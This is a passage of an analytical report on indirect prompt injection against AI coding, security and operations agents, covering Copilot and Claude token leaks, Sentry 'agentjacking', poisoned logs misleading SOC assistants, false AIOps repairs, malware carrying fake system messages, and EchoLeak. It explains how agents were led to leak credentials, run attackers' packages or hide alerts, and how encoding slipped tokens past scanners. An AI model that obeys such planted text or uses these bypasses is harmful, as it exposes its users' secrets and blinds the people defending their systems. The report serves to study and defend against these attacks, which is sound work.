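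| GitHub's Copilot Agent, which writes code for issues that people assign to it | A part of the issue that readers can't see on the page | Four credentials, including GitHub tokens | First called it a known issue, later paid $500 and said it was exploring further restrictions |

The Copilot attack is the most interesting because it got past three defences that GitHub had built around the model. The first removed secrets from the settings available to the agent's commands, but the commands could still read them from other programs on the same machine. The second was a scanner that searched the agent's work for anything that looked like a token, so the researchers had the agent encode the tokens first. The third was a firewall that restricted where the agent could send data, but it had to allow GitHub, and the agent published the encoded tokens there as part of its proposed code.

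Guan was not impressed by the fixes. Anthropic had blocked one command that reveals secrets, but he noted that another gives the same information. He did not attempt a full attack after the change. Google gave its agent new instructions but left it with the same tools. Anthropic told him that its review agent "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection".

The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* reports that none of the three vendors, including GitHub's owner Microsoft, issued a CVE or a public advisory. Anthropic had received the report in October 2025 and rated the flaw 9.4 out of 10. Companies usually rely on CVEs to learn which programs to update, so users who stayed on an old version might never hear of the flaw.

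The exposure is narrower than the popularity of the three products suggests. By default, GitHub withholds a project's secrets from workflows that run on changes proposed from outside copies of the project, so the attack on Anthropic's agent works only if the owner has relaxed that rule or the attacker already has access to the project. The Copilot attack requires somebody to assign the issue to the agent. Guan shows that the agents could leak real credentials in test projects, but he gives no success rates, names no victims and does not show how many projects are open to the attack.

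Khan had advised Cline to limit its sorting agent to reading files and a few necessary GitHub commands, and Rizwan promised that any future version would be read-only and have no shell access. These limits would have prevented the attack Khan described, but would not necessarily have protected the Anthropic key. In a laboratory test, Microsoft found that Claude Code Action, the component Cline had used, ran shell commands in a sandbox that kept secrets away from them, but its file-reading tool ran outside the sandbox. A planted instruction could therefore make Claude read the key from a system file and reveal it in a slightly altered form that GitHub's scanner did not recognise. An agent that sorts issues usually has to post replies as well as read, and a public reply is enough to expose a key. Microsoft reported the problem on 29 April 2026, and by 5 May Anthropic had blocked access to the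 files concerned.

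## Fake error reports that made coding agents run commands: Sentry

A single false crash report can make an AI coding agent run a stranger's program on a developer's computer, according to Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026). The attacker sends the report through Sentry, a service that collects errors from websites and apps, and needs no password to do so. Tenet named the technique "agentjacking" and called it a new class of attack, but conceded in the same post that the exploit itself is not novel. It is indirect prompt injection through a channel open to everyone. Tenet claimed to add scale, and the coverage repeated three numbers: 2,388 exposed organisations, more than 100 agents that acted on a false report, and a success rate of 85%.

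### How a crash report turns into a command

Sentry's customers add a small piece of its software to their websites. When a page crashes in a visitor's browser, that software sends Sentry the error message, where in the code the error occurred and some details of the circumstances. The page's code contains a key, called a Data Source Name (DSN), that identifies which project the report belongs to. Every visitor's browser downloads this code, so every visitor can read the key. Sentry considers this safe because the key only lets someone send reports, not read them or change the project's settings.

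That design was sensible while only people read the reports. But Sentry also supplies an MCP server, which developers use to connect coding agents such as Claude Code, Cursor and OpenAI's Codex to Sentry. The agents can then look up errors and try to fix them.

The attacker copies the key from the website and sends Sentry an invented error report. The attacker controls most of the report's contents. Tenet's researchers filled the message and the names of some other fields with Markdown, a simple notation for headings, tables and code blocks. According to The Hacker News, Sentry's MCP server gives reports to the agent in a template with similar formatting, so the planted text looked like part of the template. It appeared as a "Resolution" section that recommended a command. When a developer later asks the agent to fix the unresolved Sentry issues, the agent fetches the false report, mistakes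 the command for Sentry's own advice and runs it.

Tenet's command used npx, which downloads a package from npm (the registry involved in the Cline case) and runs it immediately. The package gets the same rights as the developer who started the agent, so on many developers' machines it could read the keys to the company's cloud account and the tokens for its private code.

Sentry's connector only delivered the text. The agent ran the command through its separate command-line access, which developers give it for ordinary work such as running tests. In the Supabase demonstration, one connector both brought in the planted text and ran the damaging queries. In the Sentry case, neither tool could have done the harm alone, so a company that reviewed each tool separately might have approved both.

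The package Tenet used did much less than a thief's would. According to HEAL Security's *New Agentjacking Attack Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent to Run Code*, it looked for environment variables, settings where developers often keep passwords and keys. It also checked the sizes of configuration files, including the one for Amazon's cloud, and sent a summary to Tenet's server. If that account is right, Tenet established that secrets were within reach without copying them.

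### What makes an organisation "exposed"

Tenet found 2,388 organisations with a Sentry key that it judged usable for filing a false report. It searched website code, published source code and Censys, a search engine for systems connected to the internet. Of these organisations, 71 appear in Tranco's list of the top million websites.

The accounts do not give the number of organisations Tenet examined, so its count of 2,388 has no clear denominator. A percentage would not have told us much anyway, because nearly any company that uses Sentry on a public website has a key in its pages, which the browser needs to report a crash. Four million developers use Sentry, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls*. The count probably reflects how long and where Tenet searched. A longer search could have produced a much larger number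 without anyone being in greater danger.

An organisation is at real risk only if it has also connected an agent to Sentry and given that agent a command line, and an outsider can't see either from the website. A company whose developers read every error themselves is therefore counted as exposed, just like one whose agent handles errors unattended. A key in old code may also have stopped working. Only sending a test error report would show whether it had, and it is unclear from the coverage whether Tenet sent one to each organisation.

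Hyrax's *Agentjacking is operational* (2026) puts two of the numbers together in its headline, "2,388 orgs, 85% hit rate". The 85% comes from tests in which an agent was present and read the false report, so the research doesn't support multiplying the two numbers to conclude that the attack would work at about 2,030 organisations.

### More than 100 of what

The second number is more impressive because it concerns agents that ran the package, but accounts differ on what Tenet counted. Two of the versions below come from SiliconANGLE (2026), which covered Tenet's launch as a company on 17 June, and Hackread's *Agentjacking*.

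| Account | What numbered more than 100 |
|---|---|
| Tenet Security, 9 June | Agents that acted on false errors "in controlled testing" |
| HEAL Security | Confirmed cases in which a real agent ran the package |
| Hackread | Organisations whose assistants ran the package |
| The Hacker News | Organisations against which Tenet tested the attack |
| SiliconANGLE | Enterprise environments in which Tenet tested the attack |

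The numbers of organisations, agents and package runs may differ, because one organisation may have several agents and one agent may run the package more than once. If Tenet tested 100 organisations and the attack worked at 85% of them, it worked at 85. If the attack worked at 100 organisations and they were 85% of those tested, Tenet tested about 118. Both calculations assume that the 100 and the 85% describe the same tests, which they may not.

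Unless the organisations shared their own records, the 85% success rate most likely comes from trials that Tenet watched directly. When the package ran on somebody's machine, it contacted Tenet's server, so Tenet could count successes anywhere in the world. It could not count the failures it would need to calculate a rate, because an agent that read the false report and ignored it would send nothing, and neither would an agent that never opened Sentry.

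A more useful figure would be the share of false reports filed at real organisations that led an agent to run the package. If Tenet had filed one report with each of the 2,388 organisations and agents at 100 of them had run the package, that share would be about 4%. Nobody says Tenet did this, but the example shows how far from 85% the risk to a typical Sentry customer could be.

The best-known organisation in the group is a company worth about $250 billion, whose agent ran the code, according to TechSpective (2026) and Hackread. Hyrax attributes that valuation to the parent company, so the agent may have belonged to a much smaller subsidiary. None of these accounts names the organisation.

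### Whether those organisations had agreed

Pinggy's *Agentjacking* (2026), a post on a software vendor's blog, says the tests involved "more than 100 consenting organizations" but gives no source for the word "consenting". The word may have come from Tenet's own phrase, "controlled testing", but that phrase could also mean that the researchers used a harmless package.

Several details suggest that Tenet did not have permission from everyone it tested. Tenet wrote that its research showed how easily attackers could hijack agents "in the wild". HEAL Security reports that the package labelled its messages to Tenet's server as responsible disclosure and a security scan, which would be most useful for reassuring an administrator who didn't know about the test. The confirmed cases ranged from a Fortune 500 company to individual developers, and it would be surprising if a start-up that had not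 yet launched had obtained permission from so many varied targets.

At least some of the organisations therefore probably had not agreed in advance, but the published accounts leave this uncertain. If so, the agents were running with their owners' usual settings, which would make this better evidence of how people use agents in practice than a laboratory test. It would also mean that Tenet ran its code on strangers' computers and collected information about them without asking.

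On either reading, the research belongs in the third grade of evidence, an attack shown on live products or at real organisations. However, the only evidence for the part about real organisations is Tenet's own account.

### What the 85% measures

Most accounts apply the 85% rate to Claude Code, Cursor and Codex together. *Agentjacking* (Callahan, 2026) applies it to Claude Code alone, but its byline appears to be an AI writer's, so it is a weak reason to doubt the other accounts. The accounts don't give separate rates for the three agents or identify the models they used.

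They also leave out the number of attempts. Tenet's 85% success rate would have a 95% confidence interval of about 62% to 97% if it came from 20 attempts, and about 83% to 87% if it came from 2,000.

The approval settings matter even more. Pinggy says that in most of the failed attempts, the agent asked for confirmation before running an unfamiliar package. Pinggy cites nothing for this either, but it is plausible. If it is right, the models accepted the false advice in well over 85% of attempts, and the approval prompt caused most of the failures. The successful attempts would then be those in which the agent did not have to ask, for example because the developer had switched approvals off or had already allowed npx. This fits Tenet's statement that the attack needed nothing from developers beyond their usual request to investigate errors. The attack could succeed far less often against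 an agent that asks before every new command, depending on how carefully people read the prompts.

Tenet also told the agents in advance to ignore untrusted data, but The Next Web's *Agentjacking* reports that they ran the code anyway. Pinggy says the 85% rate applies to the agents that were warned, while other accounts apply it to all the tests. Without separate rates for warned and unwarned agents, we can't tell whether the warnings made no difference or helped a little, as Supabase found its own warnings did.

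The tests covered several operating systems and at least one restricted environment. Hyrax describes a Codex agent that ran the package inside a sandbox on a build server, and concludes that the attack bypassed network restrictions entirely. The planted text did arrive over a connection the agent was allowed to use. But npx then had to download the package, and the package had to contact Tenet, so the sandbox must have allowed some outgoing traffic to unfamiliar destinations. A stricter sandbox could have stopped the attack at that point. In *Agentjacking*, Vaughan (2026) describes Codex's sandbox, approval and network settings as real defences, but considers none of them sufficient alone.

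### A finding from a company that sells the remedy

Tenet Security sells runtime security for AI agents, which means catching attacks while the agent is working. In the Sentry post, Tenet says the attack is invisible to every security control and that "the only place left to catch it is at the agent's runtime". In an undated sales sheet, Tenet calls the threat its product addresses "Agentjacking" and gives emails and customer records as the examples.

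The attack is described as invisible on the grounds that the developer or the company had authorised every action. The agent could read Sentry, npx could download packages, and the developer's account could open the files. Security products that look for known malicious programs or stolen passwords may well find nothing odd in this. But permission to use npx is not approval of this particular package, and a company can restrict what an agent runs or which addresses it may contact. According to Callahan, Tenet's own free tool, Agent-JackStop, restricts what agents run by changing the settings of Cursor and Claude Code so that a person must approve commands that come from outside sources.

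Nobody else seems to have replicated Tenet's Sentry tests. Tech Jacks Solutions points out that the 2,388 and 85% figures are both Tenet's own and have not been reproduced. Tenet presented a follow-up at the DEF CON security conference in August that extended the attack to other services and to a firewall's logs, but this was also its own work.

The evidence that this attack can work is stronger than the evidence for the reported figures. Months earlier, and with no connection to Tenet, Adnan Khan's fake error message had worked on Claude in the copy of Cline's project. There is little reason to doubt that a fake Sentry report can trick coding agents, but how often this happens in ordinary use is unknown.

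There is also no good evidence that criminals have used the technique. Hyrax calls agentjacking "operational", but its article cites only Tenet's tests. CPO Magazine's *Over 100 AI Coding Agents Taken Over Via New “Agentjacking” Attack* describes the attack as "successfully compromising several Fortune 500 companies" in testing, but Tenet reports that agents at some large companies ran a package that checked what it could reach. Neither article identifies an attacker who has stolen anything this way or a company that has lost anything.

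### Sentry's answer and the argument over who should fix it

Tenet told Sentry about the problem on 3 June 2026. Hyrax reports that Sentry acknowledged it the same day but declined to fix the underlying cause, which it called "technically not defensible". Sentry did add a service-wide filter that blocks one specific string of text. The quotation and the account of the exchange come from Tenet, so they may omit some of Sentry's reasoning.

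The filter offers very little protection because, according to Hackread, it blocks only the text Tenet used in its own tests, so an attacker could get past it with different wording. With a broader filter, Sentry would have to guess which reports were fake, because, as Pinggy points out, genuine ones often contain code and notes on how to fix a fault.

Sentry also could not solve the problem by requiring a secret key, because the visitor's browser would need the key to report a crash, and the visitor can read anything the browser has. Even a perfect check that the crash was real would not be enough, because a visitor can often cause a real error while entering text they chose, and that text may end up in the report. Vaughan calls Sentry's position "architecturally honest" because its service exists to accept whatever untrusted browsers send.

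This is a good defence of the part of Sentry that receives reports, but a weaker one of the MCP server, which Sentry also makes. The false advice was convincing because it resembled the server's own template. The server could remove formatting from outside text or clearly mark where that text begins and ends. Pinggy argues that makers of such servers should clean up their output. An attacker could still write a plain sentence recommending a command, and a model might still follow it, but the sentence would no longer look like Sentry's advice. The accounts don't compare the imitation with a plainer report, so we can't say how much these changes would help.

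Sentry said the fix belonged in software on the model's side. The strongest reason to agree is that a fix at Sentry would cover only Sentry's own data, and the same agent may also read support tickets, GitHub issues and documentation, as The Next Web notes. The agent's maker also decides what happens between reading a command and running it, so it could require approval for commands that first appeared in material from any outside service.

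That has a drawback for the people who use these agents. A developer who connects an agent to Sentry wants it to fix reported errors with little supervision, and genuine fixes often involve running commands. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* raises the same concern as Supabase, that people will tire of approval requests.

Some of the advice to Sentry's customers would not have stopped the attack Tenet demonstrated. Pinggy recommends replacing exposed keys, but a website has to publish the new key just as it published the old one, so the attacker can find that one too. Hyrax, which sells a tool for reviewing code that agents write, suggests checking each proposed change for new network connections and new uses of secrets. But in Tenet's attack, the package runs while the agent is still investigating the error. It could steal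 the developer's keys before there is any change to review, and the eventual change might show no sign of the attack. Disconnecting Sentry from agents that can run commands, which Pinggy also recommends, would work, but developers would lose the convenience that led them to connect it.

Tenet's August follow-up makes it harder for Sentry to leave the problem entirely to others, because it involves Sentry's own AI agent, Seer, which analyses errors and proposes fixes. SecurityWeek reports that Seer read a false report and adopted the attacker's fix as its own, and that a coding agent then ran the attacker's code because it trusted Seer. Even a coding agent that had learned to distrust text from strangers might accept the command when it came from Sentry's own software.

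## Log entries that misled security and operations assistants

Planting text in a log takes even less preparation than planting a false report in Sentry, which requires finding the company's key. A log is a computer's record of what happens on it, and on any machine that faces the internet, strangers supply part of the text. When someone requests a web page, the server records the requested address and the "user agent", a line in which the browser identifies itself. When someone fails to log in, the server records the user name they tried. Visitors can put almost anything in these fields, including a sentence addressed to an AI assistant.

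Security staff need an exact copy of the text an attacker leaves in a log, because it may be the best trace of what the attacker attempted. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026), which describes an AI system for investigating break-ins to cloud services, accepts that providers should record this text faithfully, but notes that doing so passes the attacker's words to every program that later reads the log. A company can't block this text the way it can close a support form to the public, because it would lose the record of the attacks.

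Many companies collect logs and alerts from all their machines in one system, called a SIEM (security information and event management). The people who watch it work in a security operations centre, or SOC. Some now have a language model summarise the entries, separate attacks from harmless events or suggest a response. Planted text can lead to three different outcomes:

- **A false summary:** the assistant gives staff wrong facts, such as the wrong source of an attack.
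- **A suppressed alert:** the assistant calls an attack harmless, so nobody looks into it.
- **A harmful action:** the assistant, or a person who takes its advice, changes a system in the attacker's favour.

An assistant can produce a false summary or suppress an alert without tools or special permissions, so restricting its database role, which would have stopped the Supabase attack, would not prevent either.

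### Three false summaries and a report to Microsoft

*Rogue AI Agents In Your SOCs and SIEMs*, first published in September 2025, describes how a consultant got language models to give false summaries of three kinds of log. The consultant worked at SpiderLabs, a research team formerly at Trustwave and now part of the security company LevelBlue. The consultant used a different, unnamed model for each kind of log and gave each a two-sentence prompt saying that it was a security assistant and should summarise the logs.

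For the web server log, he put an instruction in the user agent of an ordinary request. The model summarised the request but replaced its source address with one he had chosen. The instruction also worked when he put it in the requested URL, which anyone can type into a browser. He got the same result by adding the instruction to the user name in a failed login to SSH, a service for controlling a computer remotely.

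The third log came from Windows, which records the user name and domain of every failed login. The documentation he found limited user names to 20 characters, but Windows recorded all 120 characters he entered in each field. He used the extra room to make the model blame a payroll computer that had nothing to do with the login. The model then advised staff to check that computer and its address. An attacker could use such a false lead to distract them while the real attack continued elsewhere.

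All three demonstrations produced false summaries. The consultant also warns that attackers could hide attacks altogether or misuse an agent's tools, but he doesn't demonstrate either. He shows one result for each planted instruction and gives no success rate. The original log entries didn't change, so an analyst who opened one would have seen the true address and the strange instruction beside it. The demonstrations belong in the second grade of evidence, an attack shown in a built setup.

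A wrong address is more dangerous when software acts on it without a person checking. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (2026) warns that a company might cause its own outage by following a recommendation to block an address on all its machines. If attackers can choose the address in the summary, they might get the company to block its own payroll system or an important customer.

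The consultant reported the over-long Windows fields to Microsoft and held back the third demonstration in the meantime. In a follow-up, LevelBlue named Microsoft as the vendor and said the company had decided that the issue did not meet the threshold for immediate servicing under its public "bug bar", its criteria for how urgently a flaw needs fixing. LevelBlue doesn't quote any reasons for the decision.

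Microsoft decided only that long names in a Windows log were not a flaw urgent enough for immediate servicing, and it could still make a change later. The report was not about a Microsoft AI product, and LevelBlue did not say in its account that any of the three models was Microsoft's. We therefore can't conclude that Microsoft's own security assistant would have obeyed the instruction, or that Microsoft thinks such attacks are harmless.

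The decision seems defensible on the narrow question of field length. A 20-character limit would leave attackers less room in Windows logs, but it would also record less evidence, and the web and SSH demonstrations didn't depend on Windows. OpenClaw, the agent that the unauthorised Cline release installed, had a similar problem. PointGuard AI's *OpenClaw Log Poisoning Enables Indirect Prompt Injection Risk* reports that OpenClaw had been writing unfiltered text from connection requests into its logs, which an AI agent might later read to find faults. Its developers chose differently and released a version that cleans and shortens the text.

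### How often planted text hid an attack

Pandey and Bhujang (2026) measured how often instructions planted in log entries succeed in *Poisoning the Watchtower*. They generated artificial log entries for six kinds of suspicious activity, including password guessing and attempts to inject database commands. They added planted text to one field of each malicious entry and asked gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to label the entry, summarise it or recommend a response.

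The planted text took four forms. Direct overrides tell the model to disregard its earlier instructions. Persona attacks are written as if by someone with authority, such as a security manager. Context manipulation imitates the structure around the entry, so that the log seems to end and a verdict to follow. Obfuscated text looks encoded.

Each kind of text was tested in four setups. The first had no defense and pasted the log fields into the prompt. The second put tags around each field and told the model that the contents were untrusted data. The third used these tags and a filter that removed suspicious phrases. The fourth used the tags and limited the final answer to a few fixed forms. This made 48 combinations of text, job and setup, each with 120 malicious entries.

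In the labelling job, direct overrides never got the model to call a malicious entry benign, with or without defences. Their highest success rate in the other two jobs was 15%. Obfuscated text never worked. The other two kinds of injection were much more successful.

| Job and planted text | Undefended | Tags | Tags and filter | Tags and fixed answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling, persona | 68% | 15% | 22% | 33% |
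| Labelling, context manipulation | 17% | 17% | 22% | 16% |
| Summary, persona | 49% | 44% | 35% | 24% |
| Summary, context manipulation | 96% | 75% | 27% | 38% |
| Recommendation, persona | 34% | 11% | 21% | 20% |
| Recommendation, context manipulation | 39% | 37% | 8% | 10% |

The 96% figure for summaries counts an attack as successful if the summary accepted the planted verdict, left out the attack or gave a harmless conclusion that the entry contradicted. Pandey and Bhujang found that these summaries almost never contained an explicit "benign" label, so software that looked for that label would have missed nearly all of them. Such a broad definition can also count ordinary mistakes as successful attacks. That probably didn't happen much here, because obfuscated text scored 0% in the same job, which suggests that the model rarely left out attacks on its own.

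Fixed answers were the strongest defence on average, reducing the attack success rate from 26.6% to 11.8%. But those averages cover all four kinds of text, including two that hardly ever worked, and real attackers would use whichever kind works best. With only the most successful text for each of the three jobs, the average success rate was about 68% with no defence, 30% with fixed answers and 26% with the filter. The difference between the two defences is too small to mean much with samples of this size.

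Fixed answers did worse than tags alone against persona attacks on labelling, at 33% compared with 15%. The authors' explanation is that the restriction limits only how the model can express its judgement, and the false claim of authority has already influenced that judgement by the time the restriction applies.

*Poisoning the Watchtower* is a preprint that tests one small model and describes its results as a snapshot. The tests used no production logs, which may cut off or reformat injected text in ways that help or hurt an attacker. The model examined entries one at a time, had no tools and faced no attacker who could adjust the wording after a failure. The exact percentages are therefore weak evidence of how a current commercial product would perform.

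The paper also shows how quickly such numbers can go out of date. Pandey and Bhujang built a simple simulation of an AI analyst based on earlier research on prompt injection. It predicted that direct overrides would suppress 92% of malicious entries in the undefended labelling job, but they suppressed none when tested on the real model. Their figure for persona attacks may become just as inaccurate if developers train newer models to resist them.

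### Whether the assistant reads the planted entry

Two other studies of log assistants report very different attack success rates. Karanjai, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs*, report an average of 83.4% across three production models without defences, and 8.4% with several layers of defences. Their attacks also succeeded 76.4% of the time when they split an instruction across several log entries to get past filters that examine each entry separately. Emerging Evaluations Project's *The blind sentinel* reports an overall rate of 16.1% over 2,250 runs with five small open models.

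The lower figure is an average over very different conditions. A search program first selected log entries that seemed relevant to the analyst's question and passed only those to the model in the Project's assistant. The planted text was meant to get an attacker's email address into the summary as the contact for the incident. The attack succeeded in 60.4% of runs when one of 10 log entries was poisoned. When one of 100 was poisoned, the rate was zero because the search never selected that entry.

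Larger logs sometimes protected the assistant even when the search selected the poisoned entry. In a 50-entry log with one poisoned entry, that entry reached the model every time, but the attack never worked. Companies can't rely on this, because analysts often narrow a search to a few suspicious events, which are likely to include the attacker's entry. Repeating the poisoned entry in the 10-entry log reduced the attack's success rate to 13.6%, perhaps because the models treated the repeated text as noise.

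A commercial system may also shorten or drop a field before it reaches a model. For *Poisoning the SOC*, a poster at the DEF CON 34 security conference in August 2026, Salesforce researcher John Seymour traced attacker-controlled fields through a company's real systems. He recorded which fields made it into a production SIEM, then tested whether text in them reached and influenced the agents using the SIEM. This would help fill the largest gap in the laboratory studies, but the published abstract gives no figures and doesn't identify the agents that followed the injected instructions.

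### When the investigator has powerful tools

One set of demonstrations produced all three outcomes with the same agent. In *The Dark Side of Autonomy*, a talk at Black Hat Asia 2026, Nakajima connected an AI agent through MCP to Velociraptor, a program that lets investigators examine computers remotely. The attacker, who already controlled a Windows computer on the network, created a scheduled task (a program that Windows runs at set times) on it and planted text in the task's settings. When an analyst asked the agent to check the scheduled tasks, Velociraptor returned that text in its results.

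The results arrived in JSON, a format that separates pieces of data with brackets and quotation marks. Nakajima's text included brackets that imitated the end of the results, so the model would read the rest as separate. Different instructions in the same place led the agent to report that it had found no threat, or to flag a genuine Microsoft task as suspicious and invent reasons. The agent also ran the attacker's program with Velociraptor's high privileges and spread the attack to a connected Linux machine. The model was more likely to treat direct orders to run a program as suspicious, so the planted text presented the steps as part of the investigation.

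Nakajima then measured how often the attack made the agent hide the malicious task, testing four models with four versions of the analyst's request for the check and running each combination 50 times. When the analyst required a strict JSON answer, the attack succeeded in 12% of trials with one model and in none with the other three. With the looser requests, the success rate ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the model and wording.

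Nakajima credits the strict format for this, but the strict request also told the agent step by step what to look for. The planted text asked for a fixed sentence that had no obvious place in the required answer. An attacker who guessed the format and targeted one of its fields might have done better. Pandey and Bhujang's 33% with fixed answers is another reason for caution.

Limiting the agent's privileges had a clearer effect. Nakajima recommends giving it Velociraptor's ordinary investigator role, which allows most forensic work but blocks the commands used in the harmful actions. With that role, the agent could still hide the malicious task or blame an innocent one, because either requires only reading the planted text and answering.

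### False errors that lead to wrong repairs

Operations assistants have a different job from security assistants. They look for the cause of a fault and repair it, so an attacker can offer them a false cause together with a harmful repair. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"*, automated this attack against agents that read telemetry, meaning logs, performance measurements and records of how requests move through a system. The USENIX Security conference has since accepted the study for 2026. The attack runs as follows:

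1. The attacker's program explores a public website and sends it many faulty requests, with the planted text in every field it can safely change.
2. The website records the resulting errors, and some of the records include the planted text.
3. The flood of errors sets off an alert, which starts the agent. The researchers set the threshold at more than 100 errors in a minute.
4. The agent searches the telemetry for a cause, finds the attacker's explanation and adopts the repair that comes with it.

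The attacker doesn't need to know in advance which fields the website records. On a test social network, 120 requests left planted text in 29 records. Like the false Sentry reports, the text looked like advice on how to fix a fault. The suggested repairs were to add an untrusted source of software, return to a version with a known security hole or weaken a setting.

Pasquini and colleagues ran 180 attacks on three test applications with two kinds of agent, and about 90% succeeded. The success rate was 96% with GPT-4o and 84% with the newer GPT-4.1. It was lowest, at 82%, for a hotel booking application, partly because the application recorded only web addresses, whose encoding garbled the injected text. When the researchers replaced their false diagnoses with well-known injection phrases, none of the attacks worked, and the agent recognised the text as malicious in about half of them.

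A trial counted as a success if the agent proposed the attacker's repair, whether or not anyone carried it out. Another language model judged the trials, and the researchers checked 20 of its verdicts by hand and found no mistakes. An engineer who had to approve repairs could still refuse. But the agents sometimes added true details to the false diagnosis, such as the exact version of the server software, which would make it more convincing to a reviewer.

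The setup favoured the attacker in one respect. The applications had no real fault, so the agent could investigate only the flood of errors that the attacker had caused. The correct answer was that someone was sending bad requests. During a genuine outage, the agent would see evidence of the real cause alongside the false explanation, so the attack might succeed less often.

Pasquini and colleagues also built a defence that stopped every attack when they repeated the trials. Before deployment, it sends marked text through the application to find which fields outsiders can fill. It then replaces their contents with neutral labels before the agent sees them, so a user name becomes something like "user 12". An attacker could still use a field that the setup missed.

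Replacing visitors' text with a neutral label suits operations work because engineers can usually diagnose a fault without knowing what a visitor typed. It would suit a security assistant much less well. In Pandey and Bhujang's logs, the field with the planted text could also contain the attempted database attack, and the label would hide both.

Newer models are better at resisting false repair instructions, but some still follow them often. In *LogJack*, Shah (2026) put harmful commands, mostly disguised as repair instructions, into 32 realistic cloud logs and reports, and gave each to eight models five times. The test system intercepted the models' commands instead of running them. When the models had permission to fix problems, Llama 3.3 70B issued the planted command in 86.2% of trials and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. When they were told to report their findings without carrying out repairs,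 Llama still issued the command in 30% of trials, while every other model did so in under 2%.

The planted text appears to have affected Claude Sonnet 4.6 even though the model never issued the planted command. In 19.4% of trials it issued some other command that Shah's rules classed as dangerous, compared with none of the 50 trials with harmless logs. Claude Opus 4.6 issued the planted command in 8.8% of trials. It issued dangerous commands of any kind in 15.6% of trials with planted commands and 18% of trials with harmless logs. Llama's rate with harmless logs was 44%. An agent can therefore be dangerous without an attack, for example if it carries out old repair instructions whenever it finds them.

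Shah also tested filters meant to detect injections. Microsoft's flagged one of the 32 planted commands and Google's flagged none, though both flagged the same commands when given them without the surrounding log text. The ordinary timestamps, service names and error messages seem to have made the attack look like routine operational text.

### A test of network agents and their defences

In July 2026, *NetInjectBench* (Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues, 2026) tested three small models as agents that run computer networks. Each model received a task along with a ticket, alert, log extract, chat message or similar document, then chose one of six simulated tools, such as fetching logs or changing a device's configuration. In 40 scenarios the document contained an obvious malicious instruction, and in another 40 it contained a plausible false claim, for example that a manager had already approved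 a change.

The figures below are the percentages of attacks that ended in an unsafe action, over all three models.

| Defence | Obvious instructions | Plausible claims | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5% | 97.5% | 82.5% |
| Safety instructions in the prompt | 13.5% | 37.8% | 25.6% |
| The same, with a reminder after the document | 10.8% | 32.5% | 21.7% |
| Markers around the untrusted document | 8.3% | 28.3% | 18.3% |
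| A second check by the same model, without the document | 5.0% | 15.0% | 10.0% |
| A ban on all configuration changes | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| A check against approval records | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Attacks that made plausible claims succeeded more often than attacks that gave obvious instructions, under every defence that relied on a model's judgement. Pandey and Bhujang, Pasquini and colleagues, and Shah all found this pattern, so a company that tests its assistant only with well-known override phrases will probably overestimate its safety. Results also varied widely between models. With safety instructions in the prompt, Llama 3.1 8B took an unsafe action in 3.75% of attacks and Qwen 2.5 7B in 63.75%.

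The ban on configuration changes also blocked every legitimate change in the ten scenarios that called for one, so it is less useful than it looks. The check against approval records allowed all of these changes. This check is an ordinary program that compares the proposed change with a separate record of what someone has approved, for which device and when. A false claim of approval in a ticket does not change that record.

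The result of 0 unsafe actions in 240 attacks follows largely from the design, because none of the attacks had a valid approval and the attacker couldn't alter the records. It shows that the check worked as intended under those assumptions, which Shayoni and colleagues state. The test also stopped after one choice of tool, so it doesn't show what would happen if an agent correctly fetched a log and then found a planted instruction in it.

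### Malware with messages for AI analysts

Security companies increasingly use language models to examine suspicious files, and whoever writes a malicious program controls everything in the file. SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (June 2026) described real Mac malware that contains 38 false system messages meant for these models. The malware also steals browser data and a copy of the user's stored passwords, and gives its operator remote control. SentinelLABS has high confidence that it belongs to a group of programs aligned with North Korea.

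The false messages imitate the markers that an analysis tool might use to separate its instructions from the file's contents. They include false reports of expired access, insufficient memory, a full disk, repeated failures and security flaws. They are apparently meant to make the model treat its session as failing, so that it stops early or refuses to continue. An abandoned analysis is less useful to the attacker than a verdict of "harmless", because staff may notice and examine the file. But when an automated queue handles thousands of files, staff might never check the ones that failed.

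Nobody has publicly shown that the messages work. SentinelLABS studied the file without running it and reports no test of the messages on an AI tool and no victim whose tools they misled. The antivirus engines on VirusTotal, a service that scans uploaded files, had not detected the malware when the report came out, but this is weak evidence that the messages worked, because such engines generally look for known patterns in a file and don't follow instructions in its text.

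SentinelLABS found malware that tried to disrupt AI analysis and could steal data whether or not the attempt worked, but other accounts claimed more. TechRadar's *This macOS malware can avoid AI analysis with gaslighting prompts* presents the evasion as an established ability. A summary in the OECD's incident register, marked as AI-generated and titled *North Korea-Linked Gaslight Malware Uses Prompt Injection to Evade AI Analysis* (2026), states that the malware causes AI tools to misinterpret or abandon their analysis, which enables data theft.

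SentinelLABS credits the security firm Check Point with the first public account of such an attempt, a Windows program reported in 2025 that carried a single instruction for AI analysts. SentinelLABS also mentions more recent malware with a false header or a special string intended to stop Claude Code from examining it. Gaslight's author instead used a long series of false errors and imitated the analysis tool's markers. The false errors resemble the false diagnoses that worked so well on operations agents, but a file analysis tool has a different job and may respond differently.

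## Emails that made Microsoft 365 Copilot leak company data

Anyone who knows an employee's email address can send text that Microsoft 365 Copilot may read. Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office software, answers employees' questions using their mail, files and chats. In June 2025 the security firm Aim Security described EchoLeak, an attack in which one email from outside made Copilot send company data to an attacker's server. Cato Networks bought Aim that September. On 3 December 2026 largely the same team, now called Cato AI Labs, published three more attacks of this kind under the name ReLeak. None of the four attacks required the employee to open the email or click on anything.

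Both findings belong in the third grade of evidence, an attack shown on a live product, because the researchers attacked Copilot itself. In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral call the 2025 attack the first "real-world" exploit of its type, although the only known attackers were the researchers.

### How EchoLeak got the data out

When an employee asks a question, Copilot first searches the mailbox, stored files and Teams chats that the employee can open. It then passes whatever looks relevant to the language model, which writes the answer. As Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, explains, the attack used this search to deliver its instructions:

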